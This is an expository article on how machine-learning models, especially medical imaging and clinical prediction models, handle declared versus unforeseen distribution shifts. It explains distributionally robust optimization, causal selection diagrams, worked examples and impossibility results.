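# Robustness to declared distribution shifts and failure under unforeseen ones

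## Distribution shift and what it means to declare one

How well a machine-learning system performs on new cases depends on how closely they resemble the examples it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Researchers have developed methods that keep a model accurate under shifts its developers list in advance, but many recorded failures came from changes that nobody had listed. How much such a list improves safety is a practical question in medicine, where regulators already authorize AI devices that will be used with scanners, patients and clinical practices unlike those in their training data.

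X is the input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The training distribution P_train(X, Y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and diagnosis in the data the developers collected. The deployment distribution P_deploy(X, Y) gives the same thing for the patients the system meets in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) broadly defines a shift as any difference between two such distributions. Developers often cannot see the difference because they measure accuracy by splitting one dataset into training and test parts. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) points out that both parts then come from the same distribution by default. A high test score is therefore evidence only about patients like the ones already in the dataset.

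### How the data can change

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of software that outlines prostate tumours on MRI scans. The training patients are mostly young and the clinic's patients are older, so the clinic's images show prostates of a different size and appearance, but the correct outline for any given image is the same. A model fitted to the younger patients can remain valid for the older ones if the training set contained enough of the variation. There is no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from training.

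Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, two hospitals in an international project may grade scans on slightly different scales, so the same scan can have a different correct label at each. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this without assumptions about how the grading differs. Researchers may have to recalibrate the labels or annotate the scans again.

A change in prevalence alters P(Y), the share of patients with the disease, while the disease looks the same in those who have it. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The effect on a diagnosis can be large. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A patient with the sign has an 80% chance of disease if half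 of all patients are sick, but a 31% chance if one in ten is. P(Y | X) therefore changes too, but researchers treat prevalence shift separately because, when P(X | Y) is fixed and the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probabilities.

Real shifts rarely fit a single type. The prostate software might also move from a high-resolution research scanner to ordinary clinical ones, which changes the images for a reason unrelated to the patients. It also isn't always possible to tell from the data which type of shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and a change in prevalence cannot be told apart from data alone. In practice, however, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, developed a method that recognized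 simulated changes in prevalence 95% of the time from 1,000 images. They wanted to identify the type of shift because the remedies differ. Recalibrating outputs is often enough for a change in prevalence, but covariate shift may require retraining, and the wrong remedy can make a model worse.

### Declared, foreseeable and unforeseen shifts

Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) use the phrase "declared shifts" in describing *I-SPEC*, a method in which developers mark the parts of the data-generating process that may change and an algorithm then searches for a predictor unaffected by those changes. An example from their earlier work with Schulam illustrates the marking. A tool predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and doctors give smokers aspirin for their hearts, but the records do not include smoking. An ordinary model learns P(cancer | aspirin,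 pain), using aspirin as a hint that the patient smokes. This hint depends on local prescribing habits, unlike the effect of aspirin on pain.

So the developers declare that prescribing policy can vary, and build the predictor from P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin) instead. This predictor accounts for aspirin only through its dulling of pain, so changes in prescribing policy, however large, don't affect the prediction.

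A shift counts as declared if the developers can point to a passage, written before deployment, that names this kind of change, and to a design step or an experiment that dealt with it. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, recommended that developers report which likely shifts they had considered. Without such a report, an outsider cannot check whether a shift was declared.

The declared set is the collection of deployment distributions that the guarantee covers, and a shift to any distribution outside it is undeclared. An undeclared shift is still foreseeable if someone had described that kind of change before deployment, whether in a paper, an incident report, a standard or the company's own email. The description has to be specific enough for a tester to reproduce the change, so "conditions may vary" is too vague to qualify. If a published paper described the change, the shift was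 foreseeable even if the developers never read the paper.

The third kind is the unforeseen shift, which nobody involved had thought of and no known earlier work describes. This is a weaker finding than the other two, since one old conference paper describing the shift can overturn it. Hindsight also makes a shift seem foreseeable, because after a failure almost any cause looks like something somebody should have listed.

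No amount of diligence empties the unforeseen category. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, separates "known unknowns", the uncertain things a system's model represents, from "unknown unknowns", which it leaves out. He draws on an old difficulty in AI called the qualification problem: nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on. A car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts in order to start, and it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe. (The potato is by now so famous that it would count as foreseeable.)

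Whether a shift was foreseeable will soon matter legally in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* text of July 2026, the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy they tested for and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. This requirement applies from December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

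### A new scanner under an old declaration

Suppose the makers of an X-ray model test it on two other scanners and write, before release, that it is robust to "other scanners". A hospital then buys a scanner they didn't test, and accuracy falls. Did the makers declare this shift?

Their wording suggests that they did. But a guarantee covers only the declared set, and two trials put two distributions in that set. Results from two machines don't guarantee anything about a third unless the developers also have an argument that the results carry over. For example, if the method's predictions don't depend on anything a scanner contributes to the image, and the new machine differs from the old ones only in that contribution, then the new machine falls inside the set even though nobody tested it. Without such an argument, the shift is undeclared but foreseeable, and the best evidence that it was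 foreseeable is the developers' own phrase.

Experiments support being strict here. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes models trained with slides from two to six types of scanner and tested on all six. Consistency across scanners rose as types were added, levelling off at five. Three types brought a 27% improvement, but two similar machines from the same manufacturer helped little, so the number of scanner types alone is a poor measure of coverage.

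The choice of scanners also matters. Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*, ran a competition on outlining the heart in MRI scans. In a preliminary trial, models trained on Siemens scans performed relatively well on other makers' scans, but models trained on Philips scans performed poorly. The organizers then gave 14 teams annotated scans from Siemens and Philips, unannotated scans from General Electric, and none from Canon. They concluded that performance on scans from unseen makers needed further research.

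New machines also tend to bring other changes. Subbaswamy and Saria imagine developers whose training hospitals differ in equipment but share imaging protocols. An algorithm that relies on whatever stays constant across those hospitals will produce a model that is stable when equipment changes, but the developers will not know that a change of protocol can break it. If the hospital in the example also began taking its X-rays from front to back, a declared shift to "other scanners" would not cover that change.

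### Reactive and proactive methods

If the makers had images from the new scanner, they could adapt the model to it. Methods of this kind are called reactive because they use data from the deployment setting, often without diagnoses. A common version weights each training image by p_deploy(x)/p_train(x), so that images common at the new site but rare in training count for more. This weighting can't make up for types of image that are missing from the training set.

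Proactive methods use no data from the new setting. Saria and Subbaswamy argue for them because the deployment site may be unspecified, or may not exist yet, at training time. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) states that these methods instead rely on assumptions about the set of possible target environments. Some assume a limit on how far the deployment distribution lies from the training distribution, and offer no guarantee beyond that distance. The aspirin predictor allows a change of any size, but only in the prescribing policy.

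*Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) describes proactive methods as producing models that are stable under "unknown dataset shifts". These shifts are unknown only in the sense that developers do not know what form they will take. The developers of the aspirin tool do not know which prescribing policy they will meet, but they did have to know that prescribing could change. A small example shows how such assumptions lead to worst-case guarantees.

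### Two models, a lesion and a scanner tag

In this invented example, half of the patients in a collection of X-rays have a disease. A lesion feature appears in 80% of the sick patients' images and 20% of the healthy patients' images, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images. Each image also has a tag from the scanner. Most of the sick patients were scanned on the ward's machine and most of the healthy ones on the outpatient clinic's, so the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of training images. The two signals are independent given the diagnosis, which means that among the sick the lesion appears equally often on either machine, and the same holds among the healthy.

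Model A follows the tag and model B follows the lesion. Out of 1,000 training images, they fare as follows.

| Lesion feature | Scanner tag | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with diagnosis | agrees with diagnosis | 760 | right | right |
| disagrees | agrees | 190 | right | wrong |
| agrees | disagrees | 40 | wrong | right |
| disagrees | disagrees | 10 | wrong | wrong |

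Model A errs in 50 cases (5%) and model B in 200 (20%). Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model to minimize its average loss on the training data, so it selects A over B.

Combining the two signals cannot make a model's yes-or-no answers more accurate than using the tag alone. The signals conflict in 230 of the 1,000 images, and the tag is right in 190 of those, so the best rule always follows the tag. The lesion affects only the confidence of the answer, which is about 99% when the signals agree and 83% when they conflict.

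Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a general version of this set-up, with one signal of fixed reliability and another whose reliability varies between environments. Their version was based on a test in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where the colour of a handwritten digit matches the label more often than the shape does. In one of their cases, the fixed signal was wrong 25% of the time, and the varying signal was wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Ordinary training produced a predictor that followed the varying signal, so it was wrong 90% of the time in an environment where that signal was wrong 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues made the fixed signal the more reliable of the two, ordinary training produced a predictor that followed the fixed signal instead. Ordinary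 training favours the signal that better predicts the label in the training data, whether or not the correlation is spurious, meaning that it need not hold elsewhere. In the X-ray example, the spurious correlation is the stronger one.

A tag of this sort is realistic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network that could tell from the X-ray alone which hospital system it came from, with over 99.9% accuracy for two of them. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. Model A relies on such information by construction, but the presence of this information does not prove that other diagnostic models rely on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical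 Image Analysis* (2026) cautions about current systems.

Suppose a second hospital sends sick and healthy patients to the same machines at random. Staff there would probably describe the difference as one of scanners, and Roschewitz and colleagues classify scanner changes as covariate shift. For model A it is a concept shift, because the same image, tag included, now implies a different probability of disease. The first hospital's test set would not reveal this, because it is drawn from the same patients as the training data. Model A would score 95% on it and model B 80%.

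## How a guarantee against declared shifts works

At the second hospital, patients go to machines at random, so the tag matches the diagnosis only half the time and model A's error rises from 5% to 50%. A guarantee against declared shifts covers many distributions by bounding the error on the worst of them.

To state one, developers choose a declared set U and a loss ℓ, which is a number for how bad each answer is. The worst-case risk of a model f is then

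R_U(f) = sup_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

E_Q is the average over patients drawn from the distribution Q, and "sup" (supremum) is the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the averages are error rates.

The model's expected loss is therefore at most R_U(f) under every distribution in U. The hard part is choosing U, which has to be large enough to include the deployment distribution and small enough for the bound to be useful. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* that no predictor comes with a guarantee if training and deployment conditions can differ arbitrarily.

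Suppose U contains only the two hospitals. Model A's worst-case risk is then 50%, and model B's is 20%, its error at both hospitals. Ordinary training selects A, but a developer who minimizes worst-case risk selects B. No other rule has a lower worst-case risk than B, because the tag carries no information at the second hospital and no rule can get its error below 20% from the lesion alone.

Training a model to minimize its worst-case risk is called distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. Researchers call U the "ambiguity set", and *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes DRO as evaluating a decision under "the least favorable distribution" in that set. Control engineers and economists used the idea before it was applied to machine learning, to plan in case their models of a machine or an economy were somewhat wrong.

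Developers can rarely list the hospitals in U one by one, so they define the set by a rule.

### A ball around the training data

One rule is distance. The developers pick a measure of how far apart two distributions are and a radius ρ, and U is every distribution within ρ of the training distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats two families of distance, f-divergences and Wasserstein distances, as the canonical examples. (It also allows sets defined by limits on a distribution's mean and covariance, with no distance at all.)

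An f-divergence compares how common each case is under Q and under the training distribution P. If r is a case's frequency under Q divided by its frequency under P, the divergence is the average of f(r) over P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, f(r) = (r − 1)² penalizes large changes in frequency heavily. A ball defined by an f-divergence contains only reweighted versions of P, so it can include a hospital with more elderly patients but not one with a type of image that never occurs in training.

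A Wasserstein distance measures how much one would have to alter the training cases to turn them into the new ones. Blurring every X-ray slightly is a small alteration, so a Wasserstein ball can contain a hospital with blurry images even if training had none. However, these balls are computationally difficult to work with, and Duchi and Namkoong (2018) note in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that practical methods exist only under restrictive conditions. The developers must also decide what counts as a small change to an X-ray, and a few pixels can distinguish a healthy lung from one with a tumour.

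The f-divergence ball for subgroups is the easiest to interpret. Here U contains every distribution Q that could describe a subgroup making up at least a share α of the training patients. Equivalently, no case may be more than 1/α times as common under Q as in training. The worst-case risk is then the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. People in finance have long used the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss on an investment's worst days.

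A model with a 5% average error rate makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 patients. If a subgroup must contain at least 100 patients, the worst one contains all 50 mistakes and has an error rate of 50%. If it can contain as few as 50, the worst one has an error rate of 100%. In general, if a subgroup must contain at least a fraction α of the patients, its error rate can be as high as the average error rate divided by α, up to 100%.

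A computer doesn't have to search through all the subgroups to find this number. Duchi and Namkoong use an equivalent formula,

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a case's loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. For the model above, η = 0 gives 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and η = 1 gives 1, so the minimum is the same 50%. The formula also shows what DRO does in training. Only losses above the threshold η count, so the model improves on its hard cases, possibly at the expense of the easy ones.

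When α is one tenth, the second hospital lies on the edge of this ball, because images with a misleading tag are ten times as common there (50%) as in the training data (5%). Model A's ceiling of 50% equals its error at this hospital. Model B's ceiling is 100%, because it makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 images and a subgroup of 100 could consist entirely of mistakes. That ceiling is far above B's 20% error at the second hospital because the ball also contains imaginary hospitals where the lesion is always misleading.

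A developer who used this worst-case risk to choose between the models would pick A, as in ordinary training. The ceiling depends only on the average error, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest ceiling. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) analysed classification with f-divergence balls more generally and concluded that the method is too pessimistic and ends up behaving much like ordinary training.

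DRO can still change the result when the loss depends on the size of a mistake. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers with such a loss on 100 simulated points, then gradually rotated the true boundary between the two classes. The robust models had a higher average loss than the ordinary model before the rotation, but a lower average loss when the rotation was large.

One way to reduce the pessimism is to allow only subgroups defined by their inputs, which rules out selecting patients because they were misdiagnosed. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops a training method for such covariate shifts. In the X-ray example, the worst tenth for either model now comes from the 230 images where lesion and tag conflict. Model A is wrong on 40 of these (17%) and model B on 190 (83%).

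So A looks even better, with an error ceiling of 17%. But the second hospital is no longer in the set, because it brings a concept shift, and A's error there is still 50%. The developers need a set that allows the meaning of the tag to change but not that of the lesion, and a distance doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A graph with the changeable parts marked

A causal graph can define which shifts are declared. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. Selection diagrams, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011, are causal graphs with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. The declared set contains every distribution that results from replacing the mechanisms of the marked variables with any others, however different,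 and leaving the rest unchanged.

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues showed how to derive a predictor from such a diagram. Their example is the lung cancer tool, whose graph has arrows from smoking to cancer and to aspirin, and from cancer and aspirin to chest pain. The probability of a complete patient record splits into one factor per variable:

P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(aspirin | smoking) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

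The developers mark the third factor, the prescribing policy, as changeable. They then check whether the ordinary predictor, P(cancer | aspirin, pain), depends on the policy. It does, because aspirin is evidence that the patient smokes, and the strength of that evidence depends on the policy.

Leaving aspirin out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem. Aspirin dulls pain, so a patient's report of pain depends partly on whether aspirin was prescribed. The developers would have to leave out pain as well, and then they could only predict the overall cancer rate for every patient.

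Instead they delete the marked factor. This amounts to imagining that someone had set each patient's aspirin use by hand to the value it actually has, so that it no longer depends on smoking. Causal theory calls this an intervention and writes it do(aspirin). Three factors remain, one of which involves smoking, which the hospital didn't record. Summing over smokers and non-smokers turns P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) into P(cancer). What is left is the predictor introduced earlier,

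P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin),

and dividing by the total for "cancer" and "no cancer" gives a probability.

The last step worked because the developers could compute both remaining factors from recorded data. With other graphs, an unrecorded variable can make this impossible. An existing procedure called the ID algorithm determines whether the factors can be computed. If they can't, the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues tries smaller sets of inputs. It then compares all the predictors that can be computed and picks the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data. The researchers proved that any predictor the method returns is independent of the marked mechanisms, and that if it returns none, no predictor of this type exists.

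This property is called stability. A stable predictor gives the same prediction for the same record everywhere, but its error rate can still vary. If a hospital gives aspirin to everyone, pain becomes a weaker clue to cancer, and the predictor may well make more mistakes. Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that their predictor has the lowest possible worst-case squared error if it is equivalent to an ordinary prediction from some subset of the inputs, or if it doesn't use the marked variables. The aspirin predictor meets neither condition. For such cases, they proved only that their predictor is the best of the stable predictors.

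Deleting a whole mechanism can also discard useful information. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes an earlier method that removes only a single effect. For example, meningitis can lower blood pressure, but so do beta blockers, and prescribing habits vary. The method estimates what a patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug and predicts from that. This requires the effects of drug and disease to add up without interacting. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) ranks the options by how precisely they remove information. Dropping inputs is the least precise, deleting a mechanism is more precise, and subtracting one effect is the most precise but needs the strongest assumptions.

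### The declared-shift calculation for models A and B

The graph for the X-ray example has one arrow from disease to lesion and another from disease to tag, since the hospital sends sick patients to the ward's machine. The joint distribution is P(disease) × P(lesion | disease) × P(tag | disease). The developers mark and delete the third factor, which describes how hospitals assign patients to machines. The two remaining factors give a predictor that uses only the lesion and gives the same yes-or-no answers as model B.

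The declared set now includes every possible link between tag and disease. Each model's error depends on how often the two agree.

| Tag agrees with diagnosis | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (first hospital) | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% (second hospital) | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, every sick patient goes to the outpatient machine and every healthy patient goes to the ward machine. Such a hospital would be strange, but a declaration that lets the link change freely includes it. So A's worst-case risk is 100% and B's is 20%. No rule has a lower worst-case risk than B, because the set still contains the second hospital, where the lowest achievable risk is 20%.

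By the same calculation, A would be the better choice if the developers could establish that the tag agrees with the diagnosis in at least 80% of images wherever the model will be used. A's worst-case risk would then be no higher than B's, and it would make fewer mistakes at most hospitals. Developers who choose B for its guarantee accept four times as many errors at the first hospital.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria measured a similar trade-off on real data. They predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. A model with all the weather variables had an average squared error of 51 in the new seasons, compared with 58 for a model restricted to stable variables. But the first model's errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the second, and it did much worse in a bad season.

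Robustness doesn't always require giving up so much accuracy. Jalaldoust and colleagues constructed an example with three classifiers. The first used an unstable feature, and its error rose from at most 4% in the training environments to 49% in a new one. The second used only the direct causes of the answer, and its error stayed at 20% throughout, like model B's. The third used a consequence of the answer whose mechanism did not change, and its error never exceeded 5%. In the X-ray example, a second reliable sign of the disease might similarly lower B's error.

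Few real graphs allow a calculation as simple as the one in the table. Often the data and the graph together don't determine a classifier's error in a new environment, because many different causal models fit both. For any given classifier, Jalaldoust and colleagues search these causal models for the one under which its error is highest, which gives its worst-case risk. Their second algorithm repeats this search to look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk.

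### Invariance learned from several datasets

Developers may not know enough to draw a graph. A third approach instead uses data from several places to select inputs whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. At one hospital the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images and at the other in 50%, while the lesion agrees in 80% at both, so a method given images from both hospitals would keep the lesion and drop the tag.

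But if the second hospital had assigned its patients to machines in the same way as the first, both links would look equally constant, and the method would have no basis for dropping the tag. The declared set depends on whatever happened to differ between the training hospitals. Nobody recorded those differences, so the developers don't know which shifts their model is stable under. Subbaswamy and Saria illustrate this objection in *I-SPEC* with a case involving equipment and imaging protocols.

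I-SPEC learns a graph from the data and lets people declare the shifts. It pools the datasets, adds the hospital as one more variable, and uses statistical tests of independence to build a partial graph, in which some arrows have no definite direction. The variables whose mechanisms may have shifted are those that the hospital may directly affect. The developers decide which of these shifts to protect against, and the algorithm looks for a predictor that is stable under every complete graph compatible with the partial one.

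Subbaswamy and Saria tested this by predicting deaths in intensive care, using records of 24,787 patients from three hospitals. They added one artificial variable, the time of day of lab tests. Morning tests were associated with death at hospital 1 and night tests at hospital 3, while hospital 2 had no association. In the graph, 12 variables had mechanisms that might differ between hospitals. They declared two of these, lab time and type of admission, because both depend on hospital routine. They did not declare physiological variables such as bicarbonate levels, reasoning that if a difference in treatment changes those, the predicted risk should change too.

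They trained three models at hospital 1 and measured each one's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The medians were as follows.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shifts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protects against all 12 possible shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
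| I-SPEC, protects against the two declared shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The model that protected against everything did worst at every hospital, because it could use only 7 of the 18 variables, compared with 13 for I-SPEC. I-SPEC beat the model that ignored shifts by only 0.01 and 0.02 in the two new hospitals, even though the conditions favoured it. The researchers had created the most troublesome shift themselves and then declared it. They had also learned the graph from all three hospitals' data, including the two treated as new.

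### Worst-case shifts in a sepsis model

A worst-case risk is also useful to somebody who has no say in how a model is built, such as a regulator. With FDA funding, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria developed a way to estimate this risk for a finished model from a single test dataset, described in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2021).

The method combines a marked mechanism with a subgroup ball. The evaluator names the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, the variables that may shift, and a share s of the patients. Among subgroups of size s in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full dataset, the method then finds the one with the highest expected loss. A smaller s allows a larger shift.

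They applied the method to two models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency department visits at Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis, and they evaluated the models on 10,000 patients held out from training. The method could change which patients received a lab test, but demographics and sepsis status stayed fixed. They trained one model in the ordinary way and the other with the graph-based method from the aspirin example, to make it stable under changes in test ordering.

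A second hospital, B, provided a check on the worst-case estimate. Its patients resembled those of hospital A, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them instead of 11%. In the worst-case subgroups, the ordering rate reached 23% at s = 0.39. The ordinary model was less accurate at B than at A, and its accuracy at B was close to the worst-case estimate for that s, well within the 95% confidence interval. This result supports the estimate, but it is a single check, at a hospital in the same network and with a known difference.

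The stable model did better than the ordinary one in the worst case, but the difference was significant only when s was 0.1 or less. Hospital B's shift was much milder, even though it doubled the rate of testing. The researchers concluded that the ordinary model was safe to use under a wide range of ordering patterns, but would be weak in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

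A later application let many characteristics shift at once. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, evaluated a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model for this evaluation, imitating a system already in use. Its AUROC was 0.986 over 60,998 hospital stays and 0.919 in the worst 5%, which the method selected using 91 patient characteristics. They then searched the worst 10% for groups that a doctor could recognize, and found 13. Among these groups, the lowest AUROC was 0.81, for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

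### What has to be true

The most important condition for all these guarantees is that the real shift lies in U. Developers who don't know where a model will be used have no data to check this. A test dataset also limits which shifts they can consider. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria note that developers can't use records from an emergency department to assess how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

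The distance or the graph must also be right. Duchi and Namkoong regard the choice of divergence and radius as an open question. They suggest rules of thumb, such as tuning both on a small sample from a group where the model is known to do badly, but the formal guarantee covers only the ball the developers choose. With a graph, a single wrong arrow can invalidate the guarantee. If the scanner affects how clearly the lesion shows, model B depends on the scanner too, and its 20% no longer holds everywhere. Data can't fully determine the graph, since different graphs can fit the same data equally well. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, the researchers had to guess the graph for the bike-rental data, and their predictor had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests.

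Developers also have to deal with estimation error. The figures for A and B are exact because the example is invented. Real developers who counted 200 errors in 1,000 images could only say that B's error was probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. Worst cases are harder to estimate than averages because they depend on fewer patients. Usually, halving the error of an estimate takes about four times as much data, but for one of the larger balls that Duchi and Namkoong study, it takes about eight times as much.

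Finally, the loss has to measure the harm that matters. The sepsis study measured accuracy, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 97.9% accurate while missing every patient with sepsis. It would also be perfectly robust to the declared shifts, because sepsis status stays fixed in every distribution in the declared set. Its worst-case error would be 2.1%, however much the ordering of tests changed.

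## What the guarantee is worth when the real shift lies outside it

Model B's error stays at 20% however hospitals assign patients to scanners. Suppose the first hospital installs new image-processing software, a change the developers did not list. The software smooths the images, so the lesion feature agrees with the diagnosis in only 60% of them, but the scanner tag is unaffected. Model B now errs in 40% of cases, while model A still errs in 5%. The guarantee is still true, because the hospital with the new software isn't in the declared set U.

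The guarantee doesn't limit B's error at such a hospital. No other model could come with a limit either, unless the developers assume something about shifts outside U.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

The argument has three premises.

1. The developers choose a model using the training data and whatever they know about the distributions in U.
2. Two possible worlds can agree on all of that and still differ outside U.
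3. A model gives the same answer to the same image in both worlds.

Suppose images from the new software sometimes show a pale patch at the edge of the lung. The patch could be real disease that older software had hidden, in which case every patient who has it is sick, or it could be an artefact that appears only in healthy lungs. No earlier image had such a patch, so the training images and the data from every hospital in U are the same in both cases. A model that calls patients with the patch sick would be right about all of them in the first case and wrong about all of them in the second.

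The proof takes two lines. For any image with a patch, a model f is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so over all such images

error of f in world 1 + error of f in world 2 = 1.

The error rates of f in the two worlds add up to 1, so f errs at least 50% of the time in one of them. A coin toss also errs 50% of the time, so no model is guaranteed to do better than chance on these images. If the labels differ between the worlds on only a share d of the hospital's images, the two error rates add up to at least d, and one of them is at least d/2. For example, with patches in 30% of images, every model has an error rate of at least 15% in one of the worlds.

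More images from the hospital don't help unless somebody also establishes the diagnoses, since the images look the same in both worlds. The argument applies to model A as much as to model B, so it is no reason to go back to ordinary training. The second premise is the most open to dispute, because an engineer who knows how the smoothing works may be able to rule out one of the worlds.

### Formal versions

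*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) covers the case where developers have labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the deployment setting. It examines three common assumptions: that the inputs in the two settings have similar distributions, that some single model of the type under consideration does well in both, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for learning to succeed, and the paper proves that covariate shift can't replace either of them. If covariate shift holds with only one of the other two, there are cases where, for any learning method and any number of examples, some set of deployment labels gives the method at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

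Assuming covariate shift helps little, even though it means that the correct answer for any given input never changes. An example with inputs on a line shows why. The training inputs sit at odd-numbered positions and all have the label 0, while the deployment inputs sit at even-numbered positions and all have the label 1. No input occurs in both settings, so covariate shift holds trivially, however close together the positions are. A model that has learned to answer 0 is wrong on every deployment input. X-rays are somewhat similar, because no two are identical pixel for pixel.

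The same paper shows that reweighting, the reactive method that gives more weight to training images resembling those at the new site, can either reduce or increase error. It describes two tasks with identical training data and identical deployment inputs. Given enough data, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

Developers can't always even estimate how well a model is doing. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that complete knowledge of the training distribution and the deployment inputs determines an arbitrary model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and answers. In the X-ray example, suppose that the lesion feature appears in 320 of 1,000 images at a new hospital,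 instead of the usual 500. That count is consistent with two explanations. If the disease has become rarer but looks the same, 200 patients are sick and model B misses 40 of them. If this is a covariate shift, 392 are sick and B misses 136. B makes 200 mistakes in total either way, but it misses over three times as many patients in the second case.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) is the closest formal match to a shift outside U. It compares two models that predict a number. One has the lowest worst-case risk over a declared set of changes to the inputs. The other is the causal function, which uses only the effect of the inputs on the answer and isn't tuned to any particular set. If the real changes all belong to the declared set, the tuned model's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, but if some lie outside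 it, the tuned model can be worse.

### The reply that real worlds share structure

The two-worlds argument shows that a bad world is possible, but not how likely it is. A critic can reply that the same physics and biology apply in all real hospitals, so a world where a familiar sign reverses its meaning may be very rare.

A similar dispute surrounds the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the assumption that all problems are equally likely, because it makes training data worthless as evidence about new cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets have enough structure to be compressed a great deal, unlike almost all datasets drawn uniformly from all possibilities. It also finds that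 neural networks favour simple patterns, which suits them to real data.

This is a good answer to a general sceptic, but it doesn't help much with models A and B. "Follow the tag" is as simple a rule as "follow the lesion", so the developers can't use a preference for simplicity to predict which one will still work after a change at the hospital.

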